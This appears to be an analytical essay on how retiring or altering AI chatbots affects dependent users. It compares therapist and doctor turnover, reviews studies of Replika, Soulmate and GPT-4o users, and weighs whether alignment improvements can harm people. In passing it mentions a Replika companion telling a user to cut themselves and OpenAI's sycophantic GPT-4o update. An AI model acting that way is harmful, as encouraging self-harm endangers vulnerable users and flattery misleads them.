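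Having a substitute matters for chatbot users, as it does for users of assistive devices. Argus II users lost support years before they could have had a successor, whereas ChatGPT subscribers who lost GPT-4o could use a newer model the same day. That was probably enough for many of them. But for someone who relied on GPT-4o's particular manner, the newer model, though available and more capable, may have been no better a substitute than Orion was for Argus II users.

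Sandberg's objection mostly does not apply to chatbots, because a provider that retires a model usually stays in business. It may have good reasons to save money or computing power, but it can at least give long notice and help users switch. OpenAI gave individual subscribers fifteen days' notice before it withdrew GPT-4o, while the European Union requires six months' notice for some medical devices.

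The Amgen case shows that people can want to keep something that may be unsafe. The participants' wish to continue did not show that the drug was good for them, and a provider can make a similar argument when it withdraws a chatbot because it endangers users. The argument does not apply when a provider withdraws a chatbot because few people still choose it, and the provider then has more reason to find out who those people are before it acts.

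## Evidence from clinician turnover in therapy

When a provider retires a chatbot version, the user can usually carry on with its successor the same day. Similarly, when a therapist leaves a clinic, the client's appointments continue, but with a stranger who has a different manner and doesn't know what used to help. Researchers have studied therapy clients in this position, and much larger numbers of patients who lost a family doctor. Some counted how many people quit, some asked how people felt, and others measured whether people's health got worse, and their results differ.

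### The therapeutic alliance

Psychologists call the working relationship between therapist and client the therapeutic alliance. *An understudied species* (Zimmermann, 2019) takes the usual definition from the psychologist Edward Bordin: agreement on the goals of therapy, agreement on how to pursue them, and a bond of trust.

Fluckiger (2018) reviewed more than 300 studies and found that clients with a stronger alliance with their therapist tend to do better, across types of therapy and countries, and both online and face to face. The link is reliable but modest. Zimmermann cites an average correlation of 0.26 from earlier research, so differences in alliance account for about 7% of the differences in outcome (0.26² ≈ 0.07). Part of the correlation may exist because clients who start to feel better then rate their therapist more highly. The correlation is therefore a reason to worry about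 a change of therapist, but we can't tell from it how much harm a change does.

### How quickly clients settle with a new therapist

Zimmermann studied 124 patients who changed therapist partway through cognitive behavioral therapy at a German university clinic. Patients reported their symptoms before every session, and patients and therapists rated the alliance afterward on a scale from −3 to +3.

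Patients' ratings of the alliance fell by 0.42 points between the last session with the old therapist and the first with the new one. They then rose by about 0.11 points a session and returned to their old average after roughly three sessions. Therapists' ratings fell by 0.55 points and took about five sessions to recover. The estimates of recovery time are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 1.3 to 4.6 sessions for patients and 3.0 to 7.1 for therapists. Symptoms did not increase significantly.

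On average, patients came to trust the second therapist about as fast as they had the first, and they started with slightly more trust. But over the five sessions after the change of therapist, symptoms tended to fall in 72 patients and rise in 52. Some of the 52 might have got worse without the change.

Two smaller studies that Zimmermann describes had similar results. Flowers and Booraem (1995) found that transferred clients at a training clinic ended therapy about as content as those who had kept one therapist, though their contentment had dipped during treatment. Sauer and colleagues (2017) followed 35 clients for four sessions before and after a transfer and found that distress was more likely to increase among men and among clients who tend to avoid closeness.

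The main weakness of Zimmermann's study is that it included only patients who had agreed to continue with a new therapist. The clinic kept no data on patients who refused, and the change may have hurt them most.

### Why other studies report high dropout

*Working with Transfer Clients* (Thompson and Marmarosh, 2016) reports that as many as 69% of clients have dropped out after a transfer, citing a 1979 study by Tantam and Klerman and a 1986 study by Wapner and colleagues.

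That figure is compatible with Zimmermann's results. Suppose a clinic tells 100 clients that their therapists are leaving. Forty quit therapy, and the other 60 meet a new therapist and within a month feel as well as they did before. A researcher who counts all 100 will report 40% dropout, while one who studies only the 60 will find no lasting harm.

A dropout rate is also hard to interpret without a comparison group, because many people quit therapy even when their therapist stays. In *Impact of therapist change after initial contact and traumatic burden on dropout*, Steuwe, Berg and colleagues (2017) compared dropout among 89 hospital patients with features of borderline personality disorder, a condition that often involves intense, unstable relationships and a fear of abandonment. Each patient had a one-hour briefing with a therapist and began treatment two or three months later. For organizational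 reasons, 47 of them began treatment with a different therapist. Of these, 40.4% left treatment early, compared with 7.1% of the 42 who kept the therapist they had met.

This difference is striking because patients had known the first therapist for only an hour, but it rests on small numbers, since only three people dropped out of the second group. No patient gave the change of therapist as a reason for leaving, and the ward had discharged half of all the dropouts, usually for breaking rules. The researchers suggest that patients may have idealized the first therapist or feared that the goals they had agreed on no longer counted. If they are right, a change of therapist can matter a great deal to some people even when they have had little time to form a relationship.

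Thompson and Marmarosh report more hopeful findings alongside the 69%. They say that Wapner and colleagues and a 2011 study by Clark and colleagues found that clients were less likely to drop out if they had had a long relationship with the earlier therapist or had been through a transfer before. Zimmermann describes the same two studies more cautiously. According to Zimmermann, of the many characteristics that Wapner and colleagues examined, only previous therapy came close to predicting a successful transfer, and it missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Clark and colleagues found links only with the number of sessions a client had missed before the transfer and the number devoted to the transfer itself.

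Both studies examined which transferred clients stay, not whether transfers make people leave. Thompson and Marmarosh can therefore cite Wapner and colleagues both for high dropout and for reassurance. An earlier transfer may prepare people for the next one. But clients who leave therapy for good at their first transfer never have a second, so those who do are partly selected for coping well with change.

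### Distress

Many clients find a transfer painful even if they stay in therapy. In 1966, a psychiatrist coined the term "transfer syndrome" for their reactions. Thompson and Marmarosh list feelings of abandonment, grief, unworthiness, and anger at both the old and new therapists.

Repeated changes seem especially wearing. In *Experiences of service transitions in Australian early intervention psychosis services*, almost half of the young people and supporters interviewed talked about staff turnover. They described feeling angry, sad and "passed around", and one supporter counted more than ten care coordinators in three years. Another was always anxious about what would happen if the current case manager left. Turnover can therefore affect people who haven't yet lost anyone, because they no longer expect the arrangement to last.

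Interviews like these show what the distress is like, but not how many clients feel it, how long it lasts, or whether distressed clients later become more ill.

### Whether clients' health gets worse

There is limited evidence that high turnover in mental health services harms clients, though many people assume it does. The systematic review *Workforce Turnover in Community Behavioral Health Agencies in the USA* (Brabson, Harris et al., 2020) calls the harm "hypothesized". *Therapist turnover and client non-attendance* (Babbar, Adams et al., 2018), which examined attendance among young people at a public agency, describes the effect on clients as understudied.

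The most detailed evidence comes from two community mental health centers in the American Midwest. Between 2014 and 2016, researchers asked 328 clients which clinician they saw most often. The clients named 121 clinicians, and the researchers used staff records to see which of them left. They measured the clients' health at the start, after six months and after a year. In that time, 31 of the clinicians left, and 78 clients (24%) lost the clinician they saw most often.

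| Measure | Clients who lost their clinician, compared with those who did not |
|---|---|
| Depression | No significant difference |
| Anxiety | Worse if they had begun with low or moderate anxiety; no significant difference if they had begun with high anxiety |
| Patient activation (how actively people manage their own health) | Worse if they had begun with a high score |
| Mental functioning | Better if they had begun with a very low score |
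| Physical functioning | Worse if they were older or had begun with a high score |

The harm fell mainly on people who were doing fairly well, and some of those doing badly improved. The estimates for mental functioning, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100, show the pattern. For a woman at the rural center who was of average age and had known her clinician for an average time, losing that clinician changed her score by about

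0.87 − 0.32d

points every six months, where d is how far above the average she had started. If she started 10 points below average, she gained about 4 points. If she started 10 points above, she lost about 2, though the researchers treated only the gains at the low end as statistically significant.

People with extreme scores tend to drift back toward the average regardless, which could produce a similar pattern. The researchers reply that clients who started equally well but kept their clinician did not decline in the same way. They suggest that clients who are doing well have more to lose, and that a struggling client may get a better match the second time. They could not check either explanation because they had no information on the new clinicians or on how the centers handled the departures. Clients who later lost their clinician were also less depressed and less anxious at the start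 than those who did not.

If chatbot users resemble these clients, a provider that watches only for people in crisis after an update will miss much of the harm. Someone who keeps a job and a stable routine partly with a chatbot's help, for example, would look low-risk.

In a much larger study, *The same or different psychiatrists for in- and out-patient treatment?*, Giacco, Bird and colleagues (2018) found no clinical effect of a related kind of discontinuity. They recruited 7,302 psychiatric patients at 57 hospitals in five European countries. Some patients kept the same psychiatrist after discharge, and others had to change. After adjustment for differences between the groups, 38.9% of those who kept their psychiatrist were back in the hospital within a year, against 37.1% of those who changed. This was not a significant difference, and the researchers found none in any subgroup or on any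 other outcome.

Yet an earlier review, cited by Giacco and colleagues, suggested that patients and clinicians tend to prefer keeping the same psychiatrist. People can reasonably want continuity even if losing it does not lead to readmission. Readmission is also a crude measure that would miss a year of greater loneliness or worse sleep. These patients' change of psychiatrist was also routine and came when their care was changing anyway, whereas a therapist's resignation interrupts a relationship that both people expected to continue.

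### What happens when a family doctor leaves

Studies of family doctors are larger still, because researchers can use insurance records to follow every patient of a doctor who retires or moves away. Monsees and Westphal (2025), in *The Effects of Resigning GPs on Patient Healthcare Utilization*, followed 383,502 German patients who lost their doctor. Patients found a new one within about four months on average. But the share who saw a family doctor in any given quarter, about 70% before the loss, settled around four percentage points lower. Hospital stays that good routine care could have prevented rose by 16%, from a very low base, and moved back toward normal after about a year and a half. Deaths did not increase.

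Most patients soon had a new doctor, so Monsees and Westphal attribute the lasting effects to the care patients got next. The new doctors had more patients and ordered fewer blood tests. Over time, doctors also recorded fewer new cases of conditions such as diabetes, which Monsees and Westphal take as a sign that doctors were missing some. In Denmark, where the state regulates these transitions more closely, visits fell by about half as much.

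The new clinician can also be better than the previous one. *Primary Care Physician Practice Styles and Patient Care* (Fadlon and Van Parys, 2020) studied patients in Medicare, the US insurance program for older people, whose doctors had moved or retired. The quality of their later care depended heavily on the new doctor, and the effect lasted for years. Fadlon and Van Parys believe that switching to a better doctor could significantly improve a patient's long-term health.

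Patients also seem to do better if part of their old care arrangement stays in place. Physician's Weekly reports that Medicare patients made 3.1% more emergency visits after their doctor left, and 4.4% more if the doctor had worked alone. In a shared practice, colleagues who know the patient may still be there. *You Had Me At Hello*, a study of US military patients, argues that a doctor's accumulated knowledge of a patient has little value when the patient's needs are simple, but lets the doctor start treatment sooner when they are complex. Dependent chatbot users may be in a similar position if they have spent months working out what helps them with one version.

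Staiger, who studied doctors leaving Medicaid, the US health insurance program for people on low incomes, points out that policymakers may have to weigh better care against disrupting existing relationships between patients and doctors. Developers face much the same choice when they replace a model.

### Preparing clients and introducing the new therapist

Therapists have suggested ways to make a transfer easier, but few have tested them. Clark and colleagues recommended at least four joint sessions with both therapists, because clients who had more of these sessions were more likely to transfer successfully. This may overstate the benefit, since a client who has already decided to quit will not attend four joint sessions. Their other finding, on missed sessions, could still help a clinic notice which clients are disengaging before the old therapist leaves.

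Thompson and Marmarosh advise the new therapist to raise the subject of the old one instead of waiting for the client to. They suggest asking what was helpful in the earlier therapy and what was not, and explaining any differences in practice, such as how the new therapist handles missed sessions. They also recommend checking regularly afterward how the client finds the new relationship. Trainee therapists interviewed by them and their colleagues reported that the new relationship developed more smoothly when the client and the old therapist had talked about the ending. Almost all of these trainees had received little or no training in taking over another therapist's client.

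In interviews by Clark and colleagues (2014), clients who considered their transfer successful also said that their therapists had helped them deal with their feelings about it. Zimmermann recommends that clinics keep measuring the alliance after a transfer, so that the new therapist learns early if a client is not settling. At the German clinic, supervisors discussed each transfer with the therapist in advance, which may be one reason the patients there did well.

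### Where the comparison with chatbots breaks down

Clinicians rarely leave because the clinic has found someone better. Of the 31 who left the Midwestern centers, 26 resigned, four lost their jobs and one retired. Developers replace a model largely because they believe the new one is an improvement, so the lasting harm of an update may be smaller than turnover studies suggest. These studies are a better guide to the short-term difficulty of the transition.

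Therapy is also meant to end, ideally when the client can manage alone, and a client who is nearly at that point may lose little when the therapist leaves. But someone who uses a chatbot to organize their work may need it for as long as they have a job, and will go through every model retirement in that time. The subscribers who lost GPT-4o and then GPT-5.1 within a month were more like the young Australians who had a series of care coordinators than like a patient who changes therapist once.

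A new therapist knows that the client has lost the previous one and can ask what the old arrangement was. A developer could design a new model version to ask too, but otherwise the user has to notice what is different and explain it. But a developer has more options than a clinic. It can give the new version the full text of past conversations, which no therapist could supply from memory, and train it to keep parts of the old version's manner. It could also keep running the old version, at a cost, whereas a clinic can't make a therapist stay.

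The recovery times also don't transfer to chatbots. Three sessions with a new therapist usually take several weeks, with time to think between sessions, while a chatbot user might have three conversations in one morning. The patients at the German clinic also moved between therapists who practiced the same kind of therapy. Zimmermann warns that people may become attached to the method as well as the person, and that switching to a therapist with a different approach could be harder. By the same reasoning, users should adapt more easily to a new model that keeps the familiar structure of their conversations than to one that changes both the structure and the personality, but research on therapists cannot confirm this.

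## Evidence from changes to AI products

Since 2023, companies have changed or withdrawn many AI companions and chatbots, and researchers have studied how users reacted. These studies are more directly relevant to chatbots than studies of therapists or implants. However, most of the evidence comes from Reddit and X posts written shortly after a change, so it mostly reflects people who were upset enough to post.

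### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

The app Replika gives each user an AI companion that can act as a friend, partner or spouse. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind the app to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users worldwide. Companions that used to respond sexually to sexual messages now replied "let's change the subject". On March 24, the company let people who had signed up before February go back to their original companions.

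De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, treated the removal as a natural experiment, an event outside users' control that lets researchers compare behavior before and after it. They collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. After the removal, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive posts from 24 to 60. Part of the increase reflected busier forums, but the share of posts that were negative also rose, by about 11 percentage points. That share did not rise at the same time of year in 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023. Posts stayed unusually negative almost every day until the data ended on February 28, so the study can't show when the mood recovered.

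In April and May, De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 145 Replika users who had noticed the change, 88% of whom regarded their Replika as a partner. Most agreed strongly that they had mourned their original companion. In written comments, some compared the new companion's coldness to how abusive partners had treated them. But the researchers had no measurements from before the change. They asked people to recall a painful event, in forums where anger at the company had recently reached a record high. By then, 81% of respondents had already restored their old companion.

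*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a later paper by the same team, also covers OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025. It reports that expressions of sadness and of longing for the old version rose after both events, but that Replika users showed stronger signs of loss. This fits with surveys in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. A typical ChatGPT user therefore probably lost much less. But ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users and Replika about 2.5 million, so even if only a very small share of ChatGPT users were strongly attached, they could outnumber all Replika users.

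### Perceived loss of identity

De Freitas and colleagues propose that users mourned because they no longer saw the companion as the same individual. They build on psychological research into how people judge identity, including that of relatives with neurodegenerative diseases. That research found that changes in morality or personality made someone seem like a different person more than memory loss did. If the same is true of chatbots, a new version that responds differently may seem like a stranger even if it has access to every past conversation.

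Identity in this sense is close to behavioral predictability. De Freitas and colleagues argue that a consistent persona lets users foresee how the companion will react, which helps them trust it. But a user whose companion has turned cold may be able to predict its cold replies after a week and still feel that the companion they knew is gone.

In the survey, users who agreed more strongly that theirs was "not the same Replika as before the change" also reported more mourning. A 10-point difference in agreement went with a difference of about 7 points in mourning, both on 100-point scales. The survey can't show which came first, because people who are already grieving may be more likely to say that their companion has changed.

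The researchers therefore ran experiments in which users of various companion apps reacted to descriptions of changes. In one experiment, each of 302 users read about either a technical improvement that did not affect the relationship, an improvement that let the companion be in love with more than 600 other users at the same time, or no change. The table gives their average ratings out of 100.

| Change described | Companion has lost its identity | Mourning |
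|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 14 |
| Improvement that did not affect the relationship | 46 | 21 |
| Improvement that let it love hundreds of others | 57 | 40 |

Even the improvement that didn't affect the relationship made the companion seem different, raising the identity rating by 27 points, and it slightly increased mourning, by 8 points. Having to share the companion added only 12 more points to the identity rating but 19 to mourning, which suggests that perceived loss of identity is only part of the explanation. People seem to mourn mainly when a change damages the relationship, and to accept a good deal of change when it doesn't. This is encouraging for developers who want to correct a model's errors without altering how it treats people.

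In other experiments, users thought a companion's identity changed more when its manner became colder than when it lost its facial expressions. An option to go back to the original companion somewhat reduced negative reactions. Reading about a change is much less upsetting than living through one, so these experiments are better evidence of which changes matter most than of how much they upset users.

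Users of another companion app, Soulmate, lost their companions completely when the app closed with about a week's notice. Banks (2024) collected written answers from 58 of them around the time of the shutdown. Many described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death, and many tried to recreate their companion on another platform, according to the summary in *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that users were more likely to try this if they thought of the companion as portable, and that those who saw it as bound to the app grieved for it as dead.

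### What the GPT-4o protests can show

Lai's study covers the first days of the #Keep4o campaign, in which X users demanded the return of GPT-4o. Two researchers coded 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 13% of the posts showed reliance on GPT-4o for work, and about 27% showed attachment to it. Both appeared in 6.3% of posts, so nearly half of the work-reliance posts also expressed attachment. One person, who called GPT-4o a partner in their creative business, described losing it without notice as a huge blow. Another wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," about a companion they had named.

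Many people also objected to the way OpenAI made the change. Posts that explicitly mentioned a loss of choice were about twice as likely as others to make demands about users' rights or consent, but not significantly more likely to use the language of grief. Some of the anger was therefore about losing the choice, which a person can reasonably object to even if the new model is no worse for them.

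Wu studied the campaign over a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini to sort 61,846 original posts in several languages into categories Wu had defined. People said they wanted to keep the model because they valued the relationship and the ways of interacting they had developed over long use, found the replacements inadequate, or thought OpenAI's decisions were unreasonable. They also discussed how GPT-4o's behavior had changed while it was still available. Wu concludes that a newer version is not necessarily an effective replacement for people who used the old one. A few days before the February retirement, Fortune (2026) reported that some users were trying to avoid replacing GPT-4o by setting up their own versions through the API.

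These studies give good evidence of why some people wanted GPT-4o back, but not of how common they were. Both researchers searched for a hashtag that few people would use unless they supported the campaign. The posts Lai collected came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each. Someone who posted twenty times counts twenty times in the percentages. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* notes that a large proportion of users praised GPT-5 as more professional and capable.

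Protest samples can also miss people a change has harmed. Someone who needs a chatbot's help to write an email may be unable to join a public campaign once they lose that help. Some of those who do post may exaggerate for effect, as Lai points out. Because neither study interviewed users or tracked their health, we can't tell whether a person who wrote that they were in "full grief mode" still felt that way a month later.

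### Comparing thirty disruptions

Do and colleagues compared 30 disruptions, which they define as changes by a company that interfere with users' ongoing companionship with an AI. They started with 79 widely downloaded apps and searched separately for services that had closed. The disruptions they found took place on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In 11 of them, the company withdrew a whole service, a character or a model. In seven, it limited how much people could chat or how much of their history they could keep. In five, it restricted what they could talk about, and in four it changed the underlying model.

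Nineteen of the disruptions had a clear starting date and enough discussion on Reddit. For these, the researchers collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums devoted to the products, covering the 90 days before each disruption and the 14 days after it began. Software labeled whether each post or comment expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. It also scored the emotional tone and intensity of language associated with grief.

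The researchers then used an interrupted time series, a method that estimates from earlier trends what would have happened without the event. In simplified form, the model predicts the level of anxious expression, for example, on day t after a disruption as

baseline + earlier trend + control forums + θ + ψt

Here θ is the sudden jump when the disruption begins, and ψ is the change in the daily trend afterward. The control forums were about movies, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. If bad news made people more anxious across Reddit, posts in the control forums would probably become more anxious too, and the model could adjust for that.

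On average, the odds of a post expressing anxiety jumped by 10.1%, stress by 5.8% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. The odds are the number of posts that express something divided by the number that don't. If 100 of every 10,000 posts expressed suicidal thoughts before a disruption, an 11.5% increase in the odds would bring the number to about 111. Grief-related language also became more emotionally intense. The researchers found no clear average jump in depression or loneliness.

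These estimates are uncertain. Converted to percentages, the 95% intervals are 0.3% to 20.6% for anxiety, 0.2% to 11.9% for stress and −1.2% to 25.3% for suicidal expression. The intervals for suicidal expression and grief intensity include zero, but Do and colleagues reported both results because they used a different test, designed to keep the share of reported effects with the wrong direction to at most 5%. Suicidal expression therefore probably increased, but perhaps only slightly.

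### Broken relationships and missing support

The researchers also rated each disruption on four risks, and found much larger differences for two of them. One was a broken relationship, where the company had removed or substantially restricted something users needed to continue it, such as the model itself or a kind of conversation. The other was missing transition support, where the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations, temporary access to the old version or a refund.

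The table shows how much larger the initial jump was when each risk was present than when it was absent.

| Expression | Risk | Difference in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | Broken relationship | +45.6% | +10.2% to +90.9% |
| Loneliness | Missing support | +49.2% | +7.2% to +108.0% |
| Loneliness | Broken relationship | +35.2% | +2.7% to +77.4% |
| Stress | Broken relationship | +12.3% | −1.3% to +28.0% |
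| Depression | Broken relationship | +9.7% | −0.6% to +20.5% |
| Depression | Missing support | +7.7% | −3.2% to +19.2% |

These percentages compare two groups of disruptions, not the periods before and after a disruption. The 45.6% is therefore not the increase in suicidal expression after a company broke off a relationship. Do and colleagues put 22 of the 30 disruptions in that group. If the 19 they analyzed had the same mix, their model would imply that, with the other risks at their average levels, the odds of suicidal expression rose by about 23% after those disruptions and fell by about 15% after the other, milder ones. Part of the large difference between the groups would then come from that fall.

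The results for missing support are also hard to interpret. Only eight of the 30 disruptions came with any support, and companies chose whether to offer it. A company that let users export their conversations may have differed in other ways from one that did not. Offering support is still sensible, but the study doesn't show how much distress it would prevent.

Contrary to the general pattern, grief-related language was more positive after disruptions that broke a relationship, perhaps because people were writing fond farewells. However, the interval for this result also includes zero.

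The researchers found no clear difference in the initial jump for the other two risks, poor communication beforehand and an especially vulnerable group of users, such as children. With only 19 events, this is weak evidence that these two risks don't matter, and experiments suggest that advance warning helps.

Some of the distress seemed to fade within the 14 days. The odds of stressed expression fell by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend, a rate that would erase the average jump in about 15 days, though the interval for the decline includes zero. The extra loneliness after disruptions without support fell by 3.8% a day, fast enough to disappear in about ten days. But the researchers reported no clear decline in suicidal expression, and grief-related language became more intense over time when companies had offered no support. Fewer distressed posts may also mean that distressed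 people had left the forum rather than that they felt better.

Two features of the study limit how far its averages apply. Do and colleagues included a disruption only if they found evidence that users had reacted badly, unless it cut off access completely. A typical update, which few people complain about, probably has a smaller effect. The results also describe communities rather than individuals. Average distress on a forum can rise because upset people join or calm people stop posting, even if no one feels worse.

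The software may also have mislabeled some posts. It was about 90% accurate in earlier tests, but it works from words and short phrases. Many users describe losing a companion as a death, and the software could label their posts as expressions of suicidal thoughts. It could also mislabel the suicide hotline links that moderators posted in Replika forums in 2023.

### Whether improvements caused the distress

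Half of the 30 disruptions happened for safety or regulatory reasons. These included Replika's removal of erotic role-play and Character.AI's decision in October 2025 to bar users under 18 from open-ended chat, which followed legal pressure over a 14-year-old user's suicide. Although Do and colleagues recorded the reason for each disruption, they left it out of their statistical model, so they did not test whether making AI safer harms its users or compare safety changes with, for example, shutdowns caused by a lack of money.

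Their data also omit most of the benefits of the changes. A parent whose child never saw sexual content on Replika had no reason to post about it. Scientific American describes research on older posts by Replika users, many of whom praised the app for its support. But when one user asked whether they should cut themselves with a razor, the AI said they should. If a later change prevented such a reply, the person it protected would not have known.

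Many of the safety changes also differed from improvements to a model's accuracy, values or honesty. Barring teenagers from open-ended chat, for example, removes the main product instead of changing how it responds. Only four of the 30 disruptions changed the underlying model while leaving the companion available. One was OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which shows that users can also lose a familiar pattern of behavior when a model becomes less aligned.

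Do and colleagues rated the sycophantic update as leaving relationships intact, because users could still talk to the same model in the same ways, and the later removal of GPT-4o as breaking them. By this standard, an update that made a warm companion cold could also count as leaving the relationship intact, although the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues suggest that many users would disagree. The comparison is therefore much better evidence about the effects of removing a model or a kind of conversation than about the effects of changing a model's manner.

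### Grief, lost function and clinical harm

Studies of product changes have documented grief much better than other harms. Researchers have found it among users of several products, in both surveys and public posts. This grief seems to be more than ordinary disappointment with a product. When De Freitas and colleagues asked Replika users to imagine various losses, users expected to mourn their companion more than a favorite app, brand, voice assistant or car. A pet was the only loss they expected to mourn more. They did not, however, expect losing the companion to be noticeably more disappointing than the other losses. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) also found that users reported grief comparable to losing a person. None of these studies shows what share of all users grieve or how long the grief usually lasts.

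A chatbot update can cause both grief and a loss of function. Hollis (2026) describes Andrea, a participant in a study of autistic loneliness. According to a summary by a11y-paradise, her Replika companion, Xander, let her feel the benefits of touch without the sensory overwhelm of physical contact. An update then changed Xander's speech, gender, memory and relationship status so much that she no longer recognized the companion. She tried not to cry in front of her husband, and she refused to delete Xander while trying to get her subscription fees refunded. She felt she had lost someone she loved, and she had also lost a form of comfort that other people could not easily give her.

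There is otherwise little evidence of lost function. Users said that losing GPT-4o had disrupted their work, and some were probably less productive for a time. But none of these studies measured what people could do before and after a change, or whether they recovered after learning to use the new model. Researchers could do this when a provider announces a model's retirement in advance.

Clinical harm, such as a new episode of depression or a suicide attempt, is the most serious possibility and has the weakest evidence. Grief alone does not show that someone has become ill. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* points out that people also lose human relationships suddenly, through breakups, military deployment or death. Some Replika users reported that the 2023 change had harmed their mental health, and suicidal language probably became more common in the forums that Do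 and colleagues studied. But neither study checked for illness using diagnoses, clinical interviews or hospital records. Suicide attempts are rare enough that a survey of a few hundred users would probably miss even a substantial increase.

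## Can alignment progress harm dependent users? The argument tested

Some people grieved when a company changed or withdrew a chatbot they knew, and some said their work had suffered. Several of those changes made the chatbot safer or more honest. This suggests an argument that better alignment can itself hurt people:

1. Some users cope by means of a fixed interaction pattern.
2. Some improvements in alignment change that pattern.
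3. The change harms those users.
4. So progress in alignment can harm dependent users.

If developers also owe these users protection from such harm, they have a duty to provide it.

A single real case would prove that alignment progress can harm dependent users, though it would not show how common the harm is or whether an update's benefits outweigh it. But the premises must all be true of the same person. For example, if someone depends on short replies, an update that makes the model less flattering without making its replies longer does not change what they rely on.

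### Whether anyone relies on a fixed pattern

People can depend on a chatbot whose behavior is not entirely "fixed", as long as the features they need stay steady enough to count on. GPT-4o, for example, kept changing while people relied on it. A blind user may need text without stray asterisks and not mind what else changes.

People can also mistake a strong preference for a need. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), an interview study, quotes a ChatGPT user who worried about being emotionally dependent on it and added, "I am not blind. I see that I am." Such a self-assessment deserves some weight, but people can misjudge how they would manage without a tool, and the studies of GPT-4o's removal did not check how users managed afterward. The premise is still likely to be true, because it requires only a few people who do need the model, and GPT-4o probably had hundreds of thousands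 of daily users when OpenAI announced its retirement.

### A wiser model with the same manner

Suppose a provider replaces a model overnight with one that differs only in having better judgment. Its replies are as long and as warm as before, with the same mild jokes, but it detects that two medicines should not be taken together, or that a user who usually mentions lunch has not mentioned eating for three days.

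If a chatbot becomes safer without changing its manner, a person who uses it to plan their mornings benefits and loses nothing. When real updates harm such people, the harm therefore comes from the change in manner that accompanies the improvement, which a developer could in principle avoid.

Replacing the model with a wiser one would not work for someone who relies on the chatbot to agree that their colleagues are plotting against them, because the wiser model would stop agreeing.

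Someone who regards the chatbot as a friend may object to the swap even if they would never have noticed it. Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues suggest that even a purely technical improvement can make a companion seem less like the same individual. The philosopher Lange (2026) argues in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that such a swap replaces the participant while the record of the conversation continues. The provider could spare the user's feelings by not disclosing the swap, but the user would then keep confiding in the chatbot under a false belief about what it was.

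### Whether a harmful update can count as progress

If alignment includes what is good for the user, a critic can reject the conclusion without looking at any evidence. The critic can argue that an update is badly aligned to the extent that it harms a dependent user, and therefore isn't progress.

This standard is too strict to be useful. Hardly any update to a product with hundreds of millions of users leaves every one of them better off, so hardly any would count as progress. Even an update that stopped a model from encouraging suicide would probably not count. We would then need another word for improvements such as making a model more honest, and we could still ask whether those improvements can harm dependent users.

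The objection does point to a real distinction between building a better model and replacing the old one well. A new blood pressure drug may be better than the old one, but a doctor who switches a stable patient to it overnight without telling them has still treated them badly. In the same way, GPT-5 could be better aligned than GPT-4o even though OpenAI handled the replacement poorly. Lange (2026) similarly argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that a developer can align an AI's behavior with users' interests without aligning its own decisions with what it owes them.

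Some evidence suggests that the act of replacement matters separately. Do and colleagues cite research in which warning people before ending an immersive conversation with an AI reduced their feelings of loss, particularly among those who were strongly attached. Yet companies face few expectations or requirements to help users through the end of a companion service, according to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025).

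### Harm compared with what?

Whether an update has made someone worse off depends on what we compare their situation with. Philosophers usually give a counterfactual answer. In the version set out in Hanna's *Harm* (2015), an event is harmful overall for a person if they would have been better off had it not occurred. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) describes such accounts as dominant, though it announces a paper criticizing them.

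Another approach compares a person's life after the event with their life before it. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) defends this comparison as more plausible than the counterfactual one. A provider might instead prefer to use the life the user would have had if they had never used the chatbot as the baseline.

These baselines can lead to opposite conclusions. Dana uses a chatbot to plan her day, and Lee uses one that agrees with his growing suspicions about his family. An update changes both chatbots, and the table gives invented scores from 0 to 10 for how well each person is doing.

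| | Dana | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the update | 7 | 7 |
| Six months after the update | 5 | 5 |
| On the same date, had the old model stayed | 7 | 3 |
| On the same date, had they never used a chatbot | 4 | 6 |

In a before-and-after comparison, the update harmed both Dana and Lee by two points. Compared with keeping the old model, it harmed Dana by two points but helped Lee by two, because the old model would have made him much worse. Compared with never having used a chatbot, Dana is one point better off and Lee is one point worse off.

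The counterfactual comparison is the best guide to whether the provider should have made the update, because it compares the options the provider had. The comparison with life before the update is the easiest to observe, but it assumes that Lee would have stayed as well as he was. The comparison with never having used a chatbot measures the effect of the whole product, so it does not answer Dana's complaint. A surgeon who damages a patient's hand cannot excuse it by pointing to an earlier operation that saved the patient's life. In Lee's case, the comparison with never having used a chatbot shows that the provider did harm him, but through the old model.

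The result also depends on how far ahead we look. If Dana has a miserable month and then does better for years than she would have with the old model, the update was not harmful overall by Hanna's definition. The miserable month is still a bad effect of the transition, and the provider might have been able to prevent it.

The counterfactual comparison has a weakness that philosophers call the preemption problem. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. If it would otherwise have done so in April, the February retirement would seem to have deprived users of only two months of access. A provider could then make any retirement look almost harmless by planning to retire the model a week later anyway. Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* defends a version of the counterfactual account meant to solve this problem. For chatbots, it makes more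 sense to compare the retirement with a realistic alternative, such as keeping the model for another year or giving users six months to move.

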